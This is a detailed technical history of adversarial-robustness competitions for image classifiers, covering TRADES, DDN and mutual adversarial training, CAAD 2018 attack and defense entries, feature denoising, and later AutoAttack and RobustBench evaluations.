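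Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show that reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that has learned every strip makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its error is 50% on both measures, which is worse than the first classifier on unaltered points but better under attack.

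### What the theory bounds

The theory covers problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where the sign of the model's output f(x) gives the label. A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so training minimizes a smoother substitute φ, called a surrogate loss. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). The main result in Zhang and colleagues' paper is an upper bound:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

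R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier could reach, and R*_φ is the lowest possible surrogate loss. The function ψ depends only on φ and converts excess surrogate loss into a shortfall in accuracy. The maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x, and λ is a positive number the designer chooses.

The first term on the right limits the excess natural error, and the second limits the boundary error. For example, suppose that f(x) = 0.5 and an attacker can find an x′ with f(x′) = −0.2. The product of the two values is −0.1, so with λ = 1 the hinge loss is 1.1. Whenever x′ crosses the boundary, the product is negative and the loss exceeds 1, so the average loss is at least as large as the share of pictures that an attacker can push across.

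A second theorem shows that nobody can improve the bound for all cases at once, because it is almost exact for some data distributions and classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested how close the bound comes on real data, using a network that told handwritten 1s from 3s in the MNIST dataset. They describe the difference between the bound and the robust error as very small. It was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, but the robust error itself was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was supposed to limit.

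The bound also gives no guarantee for a particular trained network. Computing it requires the worst x′ for every picture, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. The version for more than two classes drops ψ⁻¹ and uses a different loss, changes that Zhang and colleagues call heuristics. The theory is best read as a reason for choosing the objective, and evidence that the objective works has to come from attacks on trained networks.

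### The objective and the training loop

For many classes, TRADES trains a network f to solve

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how much an attacker can change the network's output by altering the picture within the budget. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping the output steady.

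The second L can be any suitable loss between two outputs. Implementations commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For example, a two-class network might give an unaltered picture the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), where the first class is correct, and the altered picture (0.6, 0.4).

- Loss on the unaltered picture: −ln 0.9 = 0.105
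- KL divergence between the outputs: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226
- Total at 1/λ = 1: 0.105 + 0.226 = 0.33
- Total at 1/λ = 6: 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46

The network labels both pictures correctly, but the loss still penalizes the drop in confidence. At 1/λ = 6, that penalty makes up 93% of the total loss, so training will mostly go toward reducing the drop.

Each training step runs as follows:

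1. Take a batch of pictures and compute the network's output on each.
2. Add very faint random noise to every picture. Without the noise x′ would equal x, where the second term is at its minimum and has no gradient to follow.
3. Take several PGD steps that increase the second term, clipping the result to the budget each time. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhang and colleagues took ten steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.
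4. Update the network's weights to reduce the sum of both terms.

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training compares the network's output on the altered picture with the true label, while TRADES compares it with the output on the unaltered picture. If the network gets the unaltered picture wrong, only the comparison with the true label pushes it towards the right answer. But the TRADES comparison needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled pictures, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

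TRADES is closely related to adversarial logit pairing, the method used to train the ResNet-50 in the contest's starter kit. Both penalize differences between the model's outputs on the original picture and an altered one. Logit pairing chooses the altered picture to increase the model's loss on the true label, while TRADES looks for the one whose output differs most from the original output.

The weight 1/λ lets the designer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several settings and attacked each with 20-step white-box PGD:

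| 1/λ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about four. Going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only one point and lowers ordinary accuracy by two. This choice affected contest scores because a picture that a model mislabeled before any attack counted as a distance of zero.

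Petuum-CMU trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 separately with TRADES. It added up their logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and chose the class with the highest total. With data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures), the team had 550,000 pictures to train on.

### Wilson's borrowed attacks and JeromeR's nearest examples

Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang, who entered as Wilson, prepared their defense for the kind of attack the contest allowed. They first trained a network on ordinary white-box PGD examples. Then they attacked it with gradients from three other networks: a VGG11 and an Inception v4 that they had trained, and the ResNet-18 from the starter kit. They mixed the resulting images with fresh PGD examples in every training batch.

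Ensemble adversarial training also borrows examples from other networks, but it makes them with one or two large steps. Wilson's attack took repeated steps and stopped as soon as the adversarially trained network gave a wrong label, so pictures farther from the decision boundary received larger perturbations. In Brendel and colleagues' report, the team says that stopping the attack early was essential, and that they tried many times to train on borrowed examples without it and saw no improvement.

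Wilson's other idea was mutual adversarial training, in which several networks train together and take turns being attacked. At each turn, one network receives the adversarial version of a picture while the others receive the unaltered version. The attacked network's usual loss is increased by a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the average output of the others and its own output. If the others average (0.85, 0.15) and the attacked network outputs (0.6, 0.4), the penalty is 0.149.

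The penalty resembles the second term in TRADES, but other networks supply the reference output. It seems to have contributed little to the contest result. The team found it promising against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but saw only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet. The final entry combined a mutually trained ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with normal adversarial training, and a mutually trained Inception v4. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Wilson credited the combination mainly with recovering some of it. The team ran all its experiments on a single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, and noted that larger batches would have helped.

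JeromeR trained on examples from DDN, the team's own attack for finding small ℓ2 perturbations. PGD training looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. DDN training looks for the nearest picture that the network mislabels, and scales the perturbation δ back if it is longer than ε:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

The team set ε to 2.0. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is the distance produced by changing every value in a 64 × 64 colour picture by about 4.6 out of 255. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.6, the network trains on that example. If the nearest one is at distance 5, the network trains on a picture at distance 2 in the same direction, which it may still label correctly. As with Wilson's early stopping, the strength of the attack varies from picture to picture.

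JeromeR was the only one of the three teams to enter a single network, a ResNeXt-50, which is a variant of the ResNet design. The team started from a version already trained on full ImageNet and gave it nine epochs (passes through the data) of DDN training on Tiny ImageNet.

### How large was Petuum-CMU's lead?

Zhang and colleagues report that their entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean ℓ2 perturbation distance, but the organizers' rules specify a median. They may have misnamed the official score or calculated a different statistic from the same results. The difference could matter because a few images that were very hard to attack would raise the mean without changing the median.

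The winner's lead of 11.41% is modest. If the best attacks needed a distance of 4 against the runner-up, they needed about 4.46 against the winner. It is also unclear from the result how much of the lead came from TRADES. Petuum-CMU's ensemble included a ResNet-152, while Wilson used two ResNet-18s and an Inception v4, and no entry kept the networks fixed and changed only the training method.

Petuum-CMU's winning defense was at a disadvantage because the team's own attack was among the five that determined the scores. The defense therefore had to resist perturbations computed on a network that the team had trained in the same way.

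### The organizers' white-box check

The contest scores measure how much the submitted attacks had to change an image to fool a defense, and a smaller change might also have worked. The white-box tests that Brendel and colleagues ran after the contest come closer to measuring the smallest change that fools the defense.

The winning defenses were substantially more robust than the starter models against the contest's own attacks. That improvement carried over to white-box attacks only "to a small extent". The organizers published the perturbation distances in a chart, with no figures in the text. They describe no attacks designed for individual entries, so a determined attacker might have found smaller perturbations that worked.

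Some of this gap is to be expected. A defense can gain distance in such a contest by making adversarial examples harder to find as well as by removing them, and Wilson's borrowed examples were meant to improve resistance to black-box attacks in particular. Results from Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments point the same way. They compared a TRADES network at 1/λ = 1 with a network that they had trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, using the same architecture and a budget of 0.031:

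| Attack | TRADES | Mądry's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Transfer from the other method's network | 70.1% | 66.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 47.7% |

TRADES leads by three or four points under both transfer attacks, but by only one and a half under white-box attack. Most of its lead under transfer attacks comes from labeling more unaltered pictures correctly. A contest without white-box access can reward that higher accuracy on unaltered pictures.

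In the table, perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected either model, while those from an adversarially trained network degraded both substantially. This also fits what attackers in the contest had noticed about surrogates.

### TRADES under stronger attacks

TRADES does much better against white-box attacks when it gives robustness more weight. Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers that are ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with 1/λ = 6. Its accuracy was 84.92% on unaltered pictures and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, where Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47.04%. Raising the number of PGD steps to 1,000 lowered the accuracy only to 56.43%.

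When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same network in 2020, its robust accuracy was 53.08%, down from the earlier figure of 56%. With a better loss, the attack found adversarial examples that hundreds of extra steps had missed. AutoAttack's version of PGD with the usual loss left the network at 55.28%, while the version that aims at nine target labels in turn brought it down to 53.10% by itself.

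A fall of 3.35 points is small by the standards of that field. Several defenses from 2019 had claimed higher robust accuracy than TRADES, and Croce and Hein's tests reversed the order:

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Claimed | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2% | 34.2% |
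| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The lead over Mądry and colleagues' network also survived. It was 9.4 points in the original figures and 9.0 under AutoAttack. (The TRADES network faced a budget of 0.031, very slightly below the usual 8/255.)

The results for the individual attacks show no sign of gradient masking in TRADES. Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, left the network with 59.43% robust accuracy, more than any of the gradient-based attacks did. When a defense masks gradients, Square Attack tends to be the stronger attack. For example, the k-winners-take-all defense kept at least 32% robust accuracy against each gradient-based attack, but only 20% against Square Attack.

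In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the original TRADES network 67th of 99 on its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, where an undefended network ranked last. TRADES's robust accuracy was still 53.08%, so the leaderboard had recorded no stronger attack on it in the six years since AutoAttack appeared. The top entry had 73.71%. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another evaluation had lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

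Much of the 20-point gap between TRADES and the top entry has to do with scale. The top entry is a far larger network, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Among models with the same architecture as TRADES and no extra images, real or synthetic, the best on the list reached 58.04%, five points better than TRADES. The comparison is rough because these models differ in more than one way.

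### Later defenses built on TRADES

Researchers kept building on the TRADES objective by adding other techniques. Small details of training mattered about as much as some of these additions. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained TRADES and changed only one part of the method, the weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 brought robust accuracy under AutoAttack to about 54% with the original architecture. A network of the same depth but twice the width reached 54.39%, which put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack list at the time for CIFAR-10 models without extra training data.

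Retraining can also give a lower figure. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reproduced TRADES at 51.75%. Published results for the same method and architecture thus span more than two percentage points, so a new defense's claimed one-point improvement over TRADES may come from the training settings.

The same comparison lists 57.10% for a later defense that combines TRADES with two techniques that disturb the network's weights during training. The comparison copied this figure from the paper that introduced the defense. The defense also labels 86.10% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it did not gain robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy.

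Another successor, *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), uses an ordinarily trained network to guide the robust one, in order to recover the accuracy that TRADES gives up. One version, combined with TRADES, reached 88.22% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 3.3 points more than TRADES alone. In the paper's tests, its robust accuracy was also slightly higher, 57.55% against 56.61%. The gain on unaltered pictures held up, but on RobustBench, under AutoAttack, the model's robust accuracy is 52.86%, just below that of the original TRADES network.

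All these results use ℓ∞ budgets, while the contest measured ℓ2 distance. At least one paper, *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), tested TRADES at an ℓ2 budget. The researchers used it to train two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 0.5. At that budget, robust accuracy was 68.81% with the official code's settings and 71.02% with the researchers' own. At twice the distance, the model with the official settings did better, with 43.80% against 39.53%. The researchers judged their version of TRADES slightly better than standard adversarial training, but their own method, RATIO, outperformed both versions of TRADES.

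### DDN training and the submitted models

The robust accuracy reported for DDN training fell even less in later testing than that of TRADES. JeromeR's members and their co-authors had reported 67.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and Croce and Hein measured 66.44% under AutoAttack. The model classified 89.05% of unaltered images correctly.

That result put DDN training fourth among the five CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, whose scores ranged from 66.09% to 72.91%. Later models score much higher, and the leader in Croce and colleagues' current list for the same budget has 84.97%. DDN training gave roughly the robustness its inventors claimed, but it did not become the strongest way to train against ℓ2 attacks.

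Mutual adversarial training, Wilson's method, appears in neither Croce and Hein's tests nor RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list. The team's own account gives little reason to expect it to do well on larger images.

These later tests applied the training methods to other networks and images. The TRADES figures come from a single WideResNet on CIFAR-10, while the contest entry was an ensemble of three ResNets on Tiny ImageNet. The DDN figures also come from a WideResNet, according to the *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* (2019), while the contest entry was a ResNeXt-50. Under attack, an ensemble can behave differently from any of its members, and robustness on CIFAR-10's ten classes of 32 × 32 images may not predict robustness on Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes of larger images.

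The main evidence on the submitted models is the organizers' white-box check, which showed only a small improvement over the starter models. Croce and Hein did not test Tiny ImageNet models, and RobustBench has no track for them, so it is unknown whether the winning entries would have kept their order under AutoAttack. The rules required finalists to release their code, and anyone attempting such a test could start from that code.

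## GeekPwn's contests: the 2018 online competition and the live events

GeekPwn is a contest in which hackers demonstrate attacks on smart devices and AI systems. Wang Qi, head of the security company KEEN, founded it in 2014. At the 2016 event, Goodfellow showed a picture of a panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon after a slight change to its pixels, according to a GeekPwn-sponsored TechNode article, *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018). In May 2018, GeekPwn launched the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018) with Goodfellow, his Google Brain colleague Alexey Kurakin, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

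CAAD 2018 had an online competition and two live contests, one in Las Vegas in August and one in Shanghai in October. Unlike attackers in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which was running at the same time, CAAD's online attackers could not query the defenses and had to rely on transfer, as in 2017.

### Rules, prizes and rankings

The online competition had the same three tracks as the 2017 contest: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Entrants got 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures for development, and the organizers tested the entries on secret ones.

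*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes two changes from the 2017 rules. The organizers fixed the ℓ∞ budget at 32/255 and announced it in advance, whereas in 2017 they had varied it between 4/255 and 16/255. The new budget, eight times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, let an attack change a mid-grey value of 128 to anything from 96 to 160. Attack programs also had only one second to process each picture, down from five in 2017, although they ran on a faster GPU.

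The 2017 competitors had released their code, so CAAD entrants could start from the previous year's best attacks and defenses. They could also guess which networks their opponents would use.

Scoring for defenses became much stricter. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call the new criterion "all-or-nothing", under which a defense gets credit for a picture only if it correctly labels the versions made by all 48 attackers. Suppose a defense resists each attacker on 98% of pictures, and its failures are spread at random. The average used in 2017 would give it 98%, but all-or-nothing scoring would give it about 38% (0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38).

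Xie and colleagues applied this criterion to HGD, the denoiser that won in 2017 with an average of 95.3%. Against the five best attacks of 2017, at the new budget of 32/255, it labeled 0.04% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, or about 20 out of 50,000. Without the two attacks that hurt it most, it reached 13.4%.

Nearly a hundred teams took part in the online competition, according to GeekPwn (2018), which announced these rankings in November:

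| Place | Prize per track | Untargeted | Targeted | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $16,000 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2nd | $9,000 | Labmem2018 | TsAIL | TsAIL |
| 3rd | $6,000 | TsAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 |
| 4th | $1,000 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | dlight |
| 5th | $1,000 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin |

Sharma, Le and Alzantot competed as ysharma1126. Xie and colleagues, from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, competed as FAIR & JHU. TsAIL, the Tsinghua team that had won all three tracks in 2017, finished in the top three in each track in 2018.

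GeekPwn's announcement lists a further $38,000 in special awards for ysharma1126, exactly the sum of the team's three track prizes ($16,000, $16,000 and $6,000). All teams' track prizes already add up to $99,000 of the stated $100,000 total, so the announcement probably counts the same money twice.

### A trained generator wins the untargeted track

Sharma and colleagues first tried TsAIL's winning attack from 2017, which ran MI-FGSM on eight surrogates. They had to cut it from ten iterations to seven to meet the new time limit, and it came seventh in the development round.

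They then switched to an adversarial transformation network (ATN), a neural network that takes a picture and produces an altered version. To train one, researchers pass its output to several known classifiers and adjust the ATN's weights so that the classifiers make more mistakes. The slow gradient calculations all happen before the contest, so the attack itself needs only a single pass through the ATN. This is faster even than FGSM because it doesn't involve a classifier.

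One team had already come fourth in the 2017 untargeted track with an ATN it had trained against eight classifiers. The ATN's perturbations erased fine texture and added patterns resembling jigsaw pieces. Whatever the pictures showed, the classifiers then labeled them "jigsaw puzzle", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Sharma and colleagues took an ATN trained for a budget of 16/255 and doubled its perturbations to fill the new budget, so that a change of −11 became −22. They appear to have used the 2017 network itself. Their ATN also produced jigsaw puzzles. They write that they lacked the resources to train an ATN for the targeted track.

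They tested the attack on the 1,000 development pictures. These are the shares that each classifier or defense mislabeled:

| Classifier or defense | No attack | FGSM | MI-FGSM | ATN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.1% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 3.5% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet | 1.9% | 33.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| HGD (1st in 2017) | 1.7% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
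| Random resizing and padding (2nd in 2017) | 2.9% | 14.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Sharma team's two-bit defense | 10.7% | 26.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Sharma team's dropout defense | 22.2% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The ATN clearly beat MI-FGSM, but not all of these results test transfer to unknown models. Both attacks had used two of the HGD entry's four classifiers as surrogates, and the random resizing defense also relied on one of the surrogates. NASNet, an ordinary network that neither attack had used as a surrogate, is the cleaner test, and the ATN beat MI-FGSM by seven points on it.

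Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), a team from the University of Science and Technology of China, trained their own generators. *CAAD 2018* (a separate paper with the same short title, by a different Dong from TsAIL's) describes a training loss that pushes the probability of a picture's original label below that of the next most likely label. The team also added random noise to each generated picture before passing it to the classifiers, so that the generator would learn perturbations that survive a defender's preprocessing.

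With Inception v3 as the only surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, their best generator changed the labels given by seven other networks 90% of the time on average, compared with 31% for MI-FGSM. The noise helped most against networks with ensemble adversarial training, raising the rate on one from 58% to 83%.

Three rounds of input resizing reduced the generator's success rate against Inception-ResNet v2 from 93% to 34%, while MI-FGSM's fell to 25%. On networks other than the surrogate, the generator outperformed MI-FGSM only when the perturbation limit was above about 8/255, so CAAD's limit of 32/255 suited this kind of attack particularly well.

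Dong, Zhang and Yu claim second and third place in the untargeted track for their two generators, but GeekPwn lists Labmem2018 and TsAIL in those places. The team may have used another name for one entry, but that would explain only one of the two discrepancies.

### Targeted attacks that transfer

Sharma and colleagues had no ready-made ATN for targeted attacks, so they went back to MI-FGSM. TsAIL had won the targeted track in 2017 by concentrating on networks that defenders were likely to use, because its targeted perturbations hardly transferred to other networks. Even when Sharma and colleagues ran MI-FGSM for 1,000 iterations, NASNet gave the chosen label to only 0.52% of pictures.

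Random resizing helped a great deal, given enough time. At each iteration, the attack resizes the picture slightly and pads its border at random before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. With 1,000 iterations, this raised the success rate on NASNet to 71.5%. But the contest's time limit allowed only ten iterations, which gave a success rate of 0.86%.

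The team solved this by smoothing the gradient. Before each step, the attack replaces every gradient value with a weighted average of the values around it. Take three neighboring pixels with gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value becomes 0.2, so the middle pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbors. After ten iterations, the attacks produced the chosen label at these rates:

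| Attack | Inception-ResNet v2 (a surrogate) | NASNet | HGD | Random resizing defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothing | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The submitted version used both techniques, with random resizing at half of the iterations. Its surrogates were the five publicly available adversarially trained ImageNet networks, because the team doubted that defenders would use the ordinary Inception v3. ysharma1126 later released the code and trained networks for all its entries.

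Sharma and colleagues were surprised by the effect of smoothing and did not claim to understand it. NorthwestSec, third in the targeted track, also used smoothing. A Chinese blog post, *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, summarizes the team's technical report. The team argued that smoothing helps because adversarially trained networks have jagged gradients, with many local minima where an attack gets stuck, and smoothing removes them.

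That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that smoothing should have made attacks on the surrogates more successful. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, smoothing made those attacks slightly less successful, and all the gains came on other models. Smoothing may also help by producing coarser patterns, which survive a defender's resizing and denoising better. Brunner and Diehl had used Perlin noise for that reason in the Adversarial Vision Challenge.

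NorthwestSec got the technique from code published by toshi_k, a 2017 entrant. Toshi_k's attack was also one of the two most effective against HGD in Xie and colleagues' test.

### Third place with less than 10%

Sharma and colleagues' own defense kept only the two leading bits of each pixel value, which reduces the 256 possible values to four: 0, 64, 128 and 192. The team reasoned that this would remove any perturbation of up to 32. The defense then passed the reduced image to the five adversarially trained networks.

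That reasoning is mistaken, because an attacker can raise a value of 100 by 28 to 128, and the defense rounds it to 128 instead of 64. A change of 32 can push any value from 32 to 223 across a rounding boundary. The rounding removes some perturbations and doubles the size of others.

The defense's accuracy was 2.0% under the team's ATN attack, compared with 39.6% under MI-FGSM. Adding random noise to the input raised accuracy under the ATN to 23.8%. The team then changed the defense to output its second-ranked class whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised accuracy to 42.0%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they could make this last improvement only because they knew exactly which attack they were submitting.

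The defense came third. The winner scored 50.6%, and TsAIL came second with 40.8%. According to Xie and colleagues, every other defense scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

### The feature denoising block

Xie and colleagues first observed how an adversarial image changes a network's feature maps, the grids of numbers computed in its intermediate layers. They altered a photograph of a digital clock so that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it as a space heater. The features they plotted responded mainly to the clock in the original photograph, but also responded strongly to irrelevant parts of the scene in the altered one. A perturbation that is small in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers. They could show this noise in pictures but found no good way to measure it and compare it between networks.

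Their remedy was to put denoising blocks inside the network. Whereas HGD cleaned the pixels, a feature denoising block works on the intermediate features, and the designers train it together with all the other layers. The most effective version averages features across the whole picture:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

xᵢ is the list of features at position i, f gives the weight of every other position j, and the constant C scales the result. In the best-performing version, f is larger for positions whose features match according to a learned comparison, and C makes the weights add up to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention in transformers, the networks behind modern language models, except that it averages the original features directly.

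Suppose an attack has raised a feature to 5 at one position, while the same feature is 1 at two other positions that closely resemble it. If the attacked position has a weight of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, the weighted average is 0.4 · 5 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.3 · 1 = 2.6, which removes more than half of the spike.

Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block passes the average through a small learned layer, a 1 × 1 convolution, and adds the result to the original features. Training sets the balance between the two. Without the convolution, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the original features the network failed to train.

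### Adversarial training on 128 GPUs

Sharma and colleagues had dismissed adversarial training on full ImageNet as computationally impractical for entrants, but Xie and colleagues had the resources to do it. For every batch of images, they ran 30 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then updated the network on the altered images alone. This takes roughly 30 times as much computing as ordinary training.

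Training ran on 128 GPUs at once, with 4,096 images in each batch. A ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours to train, or about 6,700 GPU-hours. On a single GPU of the same type, it would have taken about nine months.

### How much came from the block?

Xie and colleagues trained networks with and without the blocks in the same way, which lets readers separate the two contributions. The white-box columns below use PGD with a budget of 16/255. The last column uses the five best attacks of 2017, a budget of 32/255 and all-or-nothing scoring.

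| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Unaltered pictures | White-box, 10 steps | White-box, 2,000 steps | Five attacks from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| Four blocks without the averaging step | | | | 44.1% |
| Four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% |
| Denoising blocks throughout the network | | | | 49.5% |

Most of the robustness came from the training. The best earlier result under the ten-step white-box attack was 27.9%, for an Inception v3 trained with adversarial logit pairing. Xie and colleagues' network reached 52.5% without denoising blocks, and adding four blocks raised that by 3.2 points. Some of the gain from 27.9% to 52.5% must come from the larger network and other differences in the setup.

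In the transfer test, training alone accounts for 43.1 of the best model's 49.5 points. Adding four denoising blocks raised the score by 3.3 points, but the same blocks without their averaging step also raised it by one point. Placing blocks throughout the network added 6.4 points in total. That version had no matching control, so some of the gain may be due to the extra layers.

Xie and colleagues also tried simpler filters that take the mean or median of a small neighborhood. Under white-box attack, all of them did better than blocks with no filter. In the transfer test, they scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no better than the block without averaging. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeat runs of the adversarially trained networks to show how much scores vary by chance.

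The blocks also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by three points, almost as much as they raised it under white-box attack. Without the blocks, accuracy under the ten-step attack was about 84% of accuracy on unaltered pictures, and with them it was about 85%. At 2,000 steps the figures were 63% and 65%. So the blocks seem to have made the adversarially trained network a better classifier in general, and only slightly harder to fool on the pictures it could already label.

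But that improvement was specific to adversarial training. With ordinary training, the same blocks changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that some network designs are particularly suited to robustness, and that ordinary accuracy tests would not show this.

### The winning entry and its later tests

For the contest, the team used a larger network, a ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks throughout. Xie and colleagues report in their paper that it was 50.6% accurate against 48 unknown attackers. GeekPwn's announcement confirms the team's first place but doesn't include accuracy scores.

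The ablation used the ResNet-152, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the winner's lead of almost ten points came from the denoising blocks and how much from training. The lead is larger than the 6.4 points the blocks added in those tests. TsAIL's defense may also have differed in many other ways.

The winning network was strong against transferred attacks, but it was no stronger under white-box attack than the ResNet-152 with four blocks. It scored 56.0% under ten steps of PGD and 40.4% under 100 steps, while the ResNet-152 scored 55.7% and 45.5%. The training settings differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra blocks.

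Feature denoising nonetheless did far better in white-box tests than HGD, which had failed completely at a budget of 4/255. Xie and colleagues attacked their ResNet-152 with PGD at 16/255, computing gradients through the denoising blocks, and the model kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps. The last 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly.

But their white-box attacks were all targeted, following earlier ImageNet studies. The attacker had to make the network output a randomly chosen label out of 1,000. Getting a terrier classified as an airliner is much harder than getting it classified as another breed of terrier, which would be enough for an untargeted attack. The 42.6% is therefore probably higher than the network would score against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, and it is not comparable with RobustBench's figures. The tests also predate AutoAttack.

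The ResNet-152 from the feature denoising paper reappeared in 2021 as a target in a white-box contest held with a CVPR workshop. The contest ran on ARES, a platform for testing robustness, and used untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, list it among the 15 secret models of the later stages. They published only each attack's average over all 15, and 13 of those were CIFAR-10 models, so readers can't tell from the contest results how well feature denoising held up.

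### The live contests

The Las Vegas contest took place on August 11, 2018, at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) promotes it as the first capture-the-flag contest in machine learning, a name taken from a security game in which teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. Six teams took part, and the organizers matched them at random on the spot.

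Each team had to make targeted adversarial examples from pictures it received at the event, without knowing anything about the opponent's model or being able to query it. Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense Tsinghua University TSAIL team again won* (2018), a rough machine translation, describes the winning attack. TSAIL reused its 2017 method, a momentum-based attack on an ensemble of common networks such as Inception v4, ResNet and DenseNet. NorthwestSec came second and YYZZ third.

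Alibaba Cloud's article also covers defensive research by the Tsinghua group, though it is unclear whether the team used it at the event. One method trains a network to spread the probability it doesn't assign to the correct class evenly over the wrong ones. If such a network gives a normal picture probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an output of 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 looks suspicious, even though the top label has the same confidence. The method is meant to detect and reject adversarial examples, whereas CAAD's online defense track required a correct label for each picture.

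The Shanghai final, on October 24, was more like a stage show. Xie and his colleague Yuxin Wu, who had just won the online defense track, entered as attackers under the name IYSWIM ("if you see what I mean"). According to Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, the teams had to make recognition systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, classify missiles as safe objects, and identify the event's host, the television presenter Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

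The last task used celebrity recognition in Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. IYSWIM succeeded within 20 minutes and was the only team to complete all three tasks. The other five teams made about 90 unsuccessful attempts between them. OWLET came second and TsAIL third.

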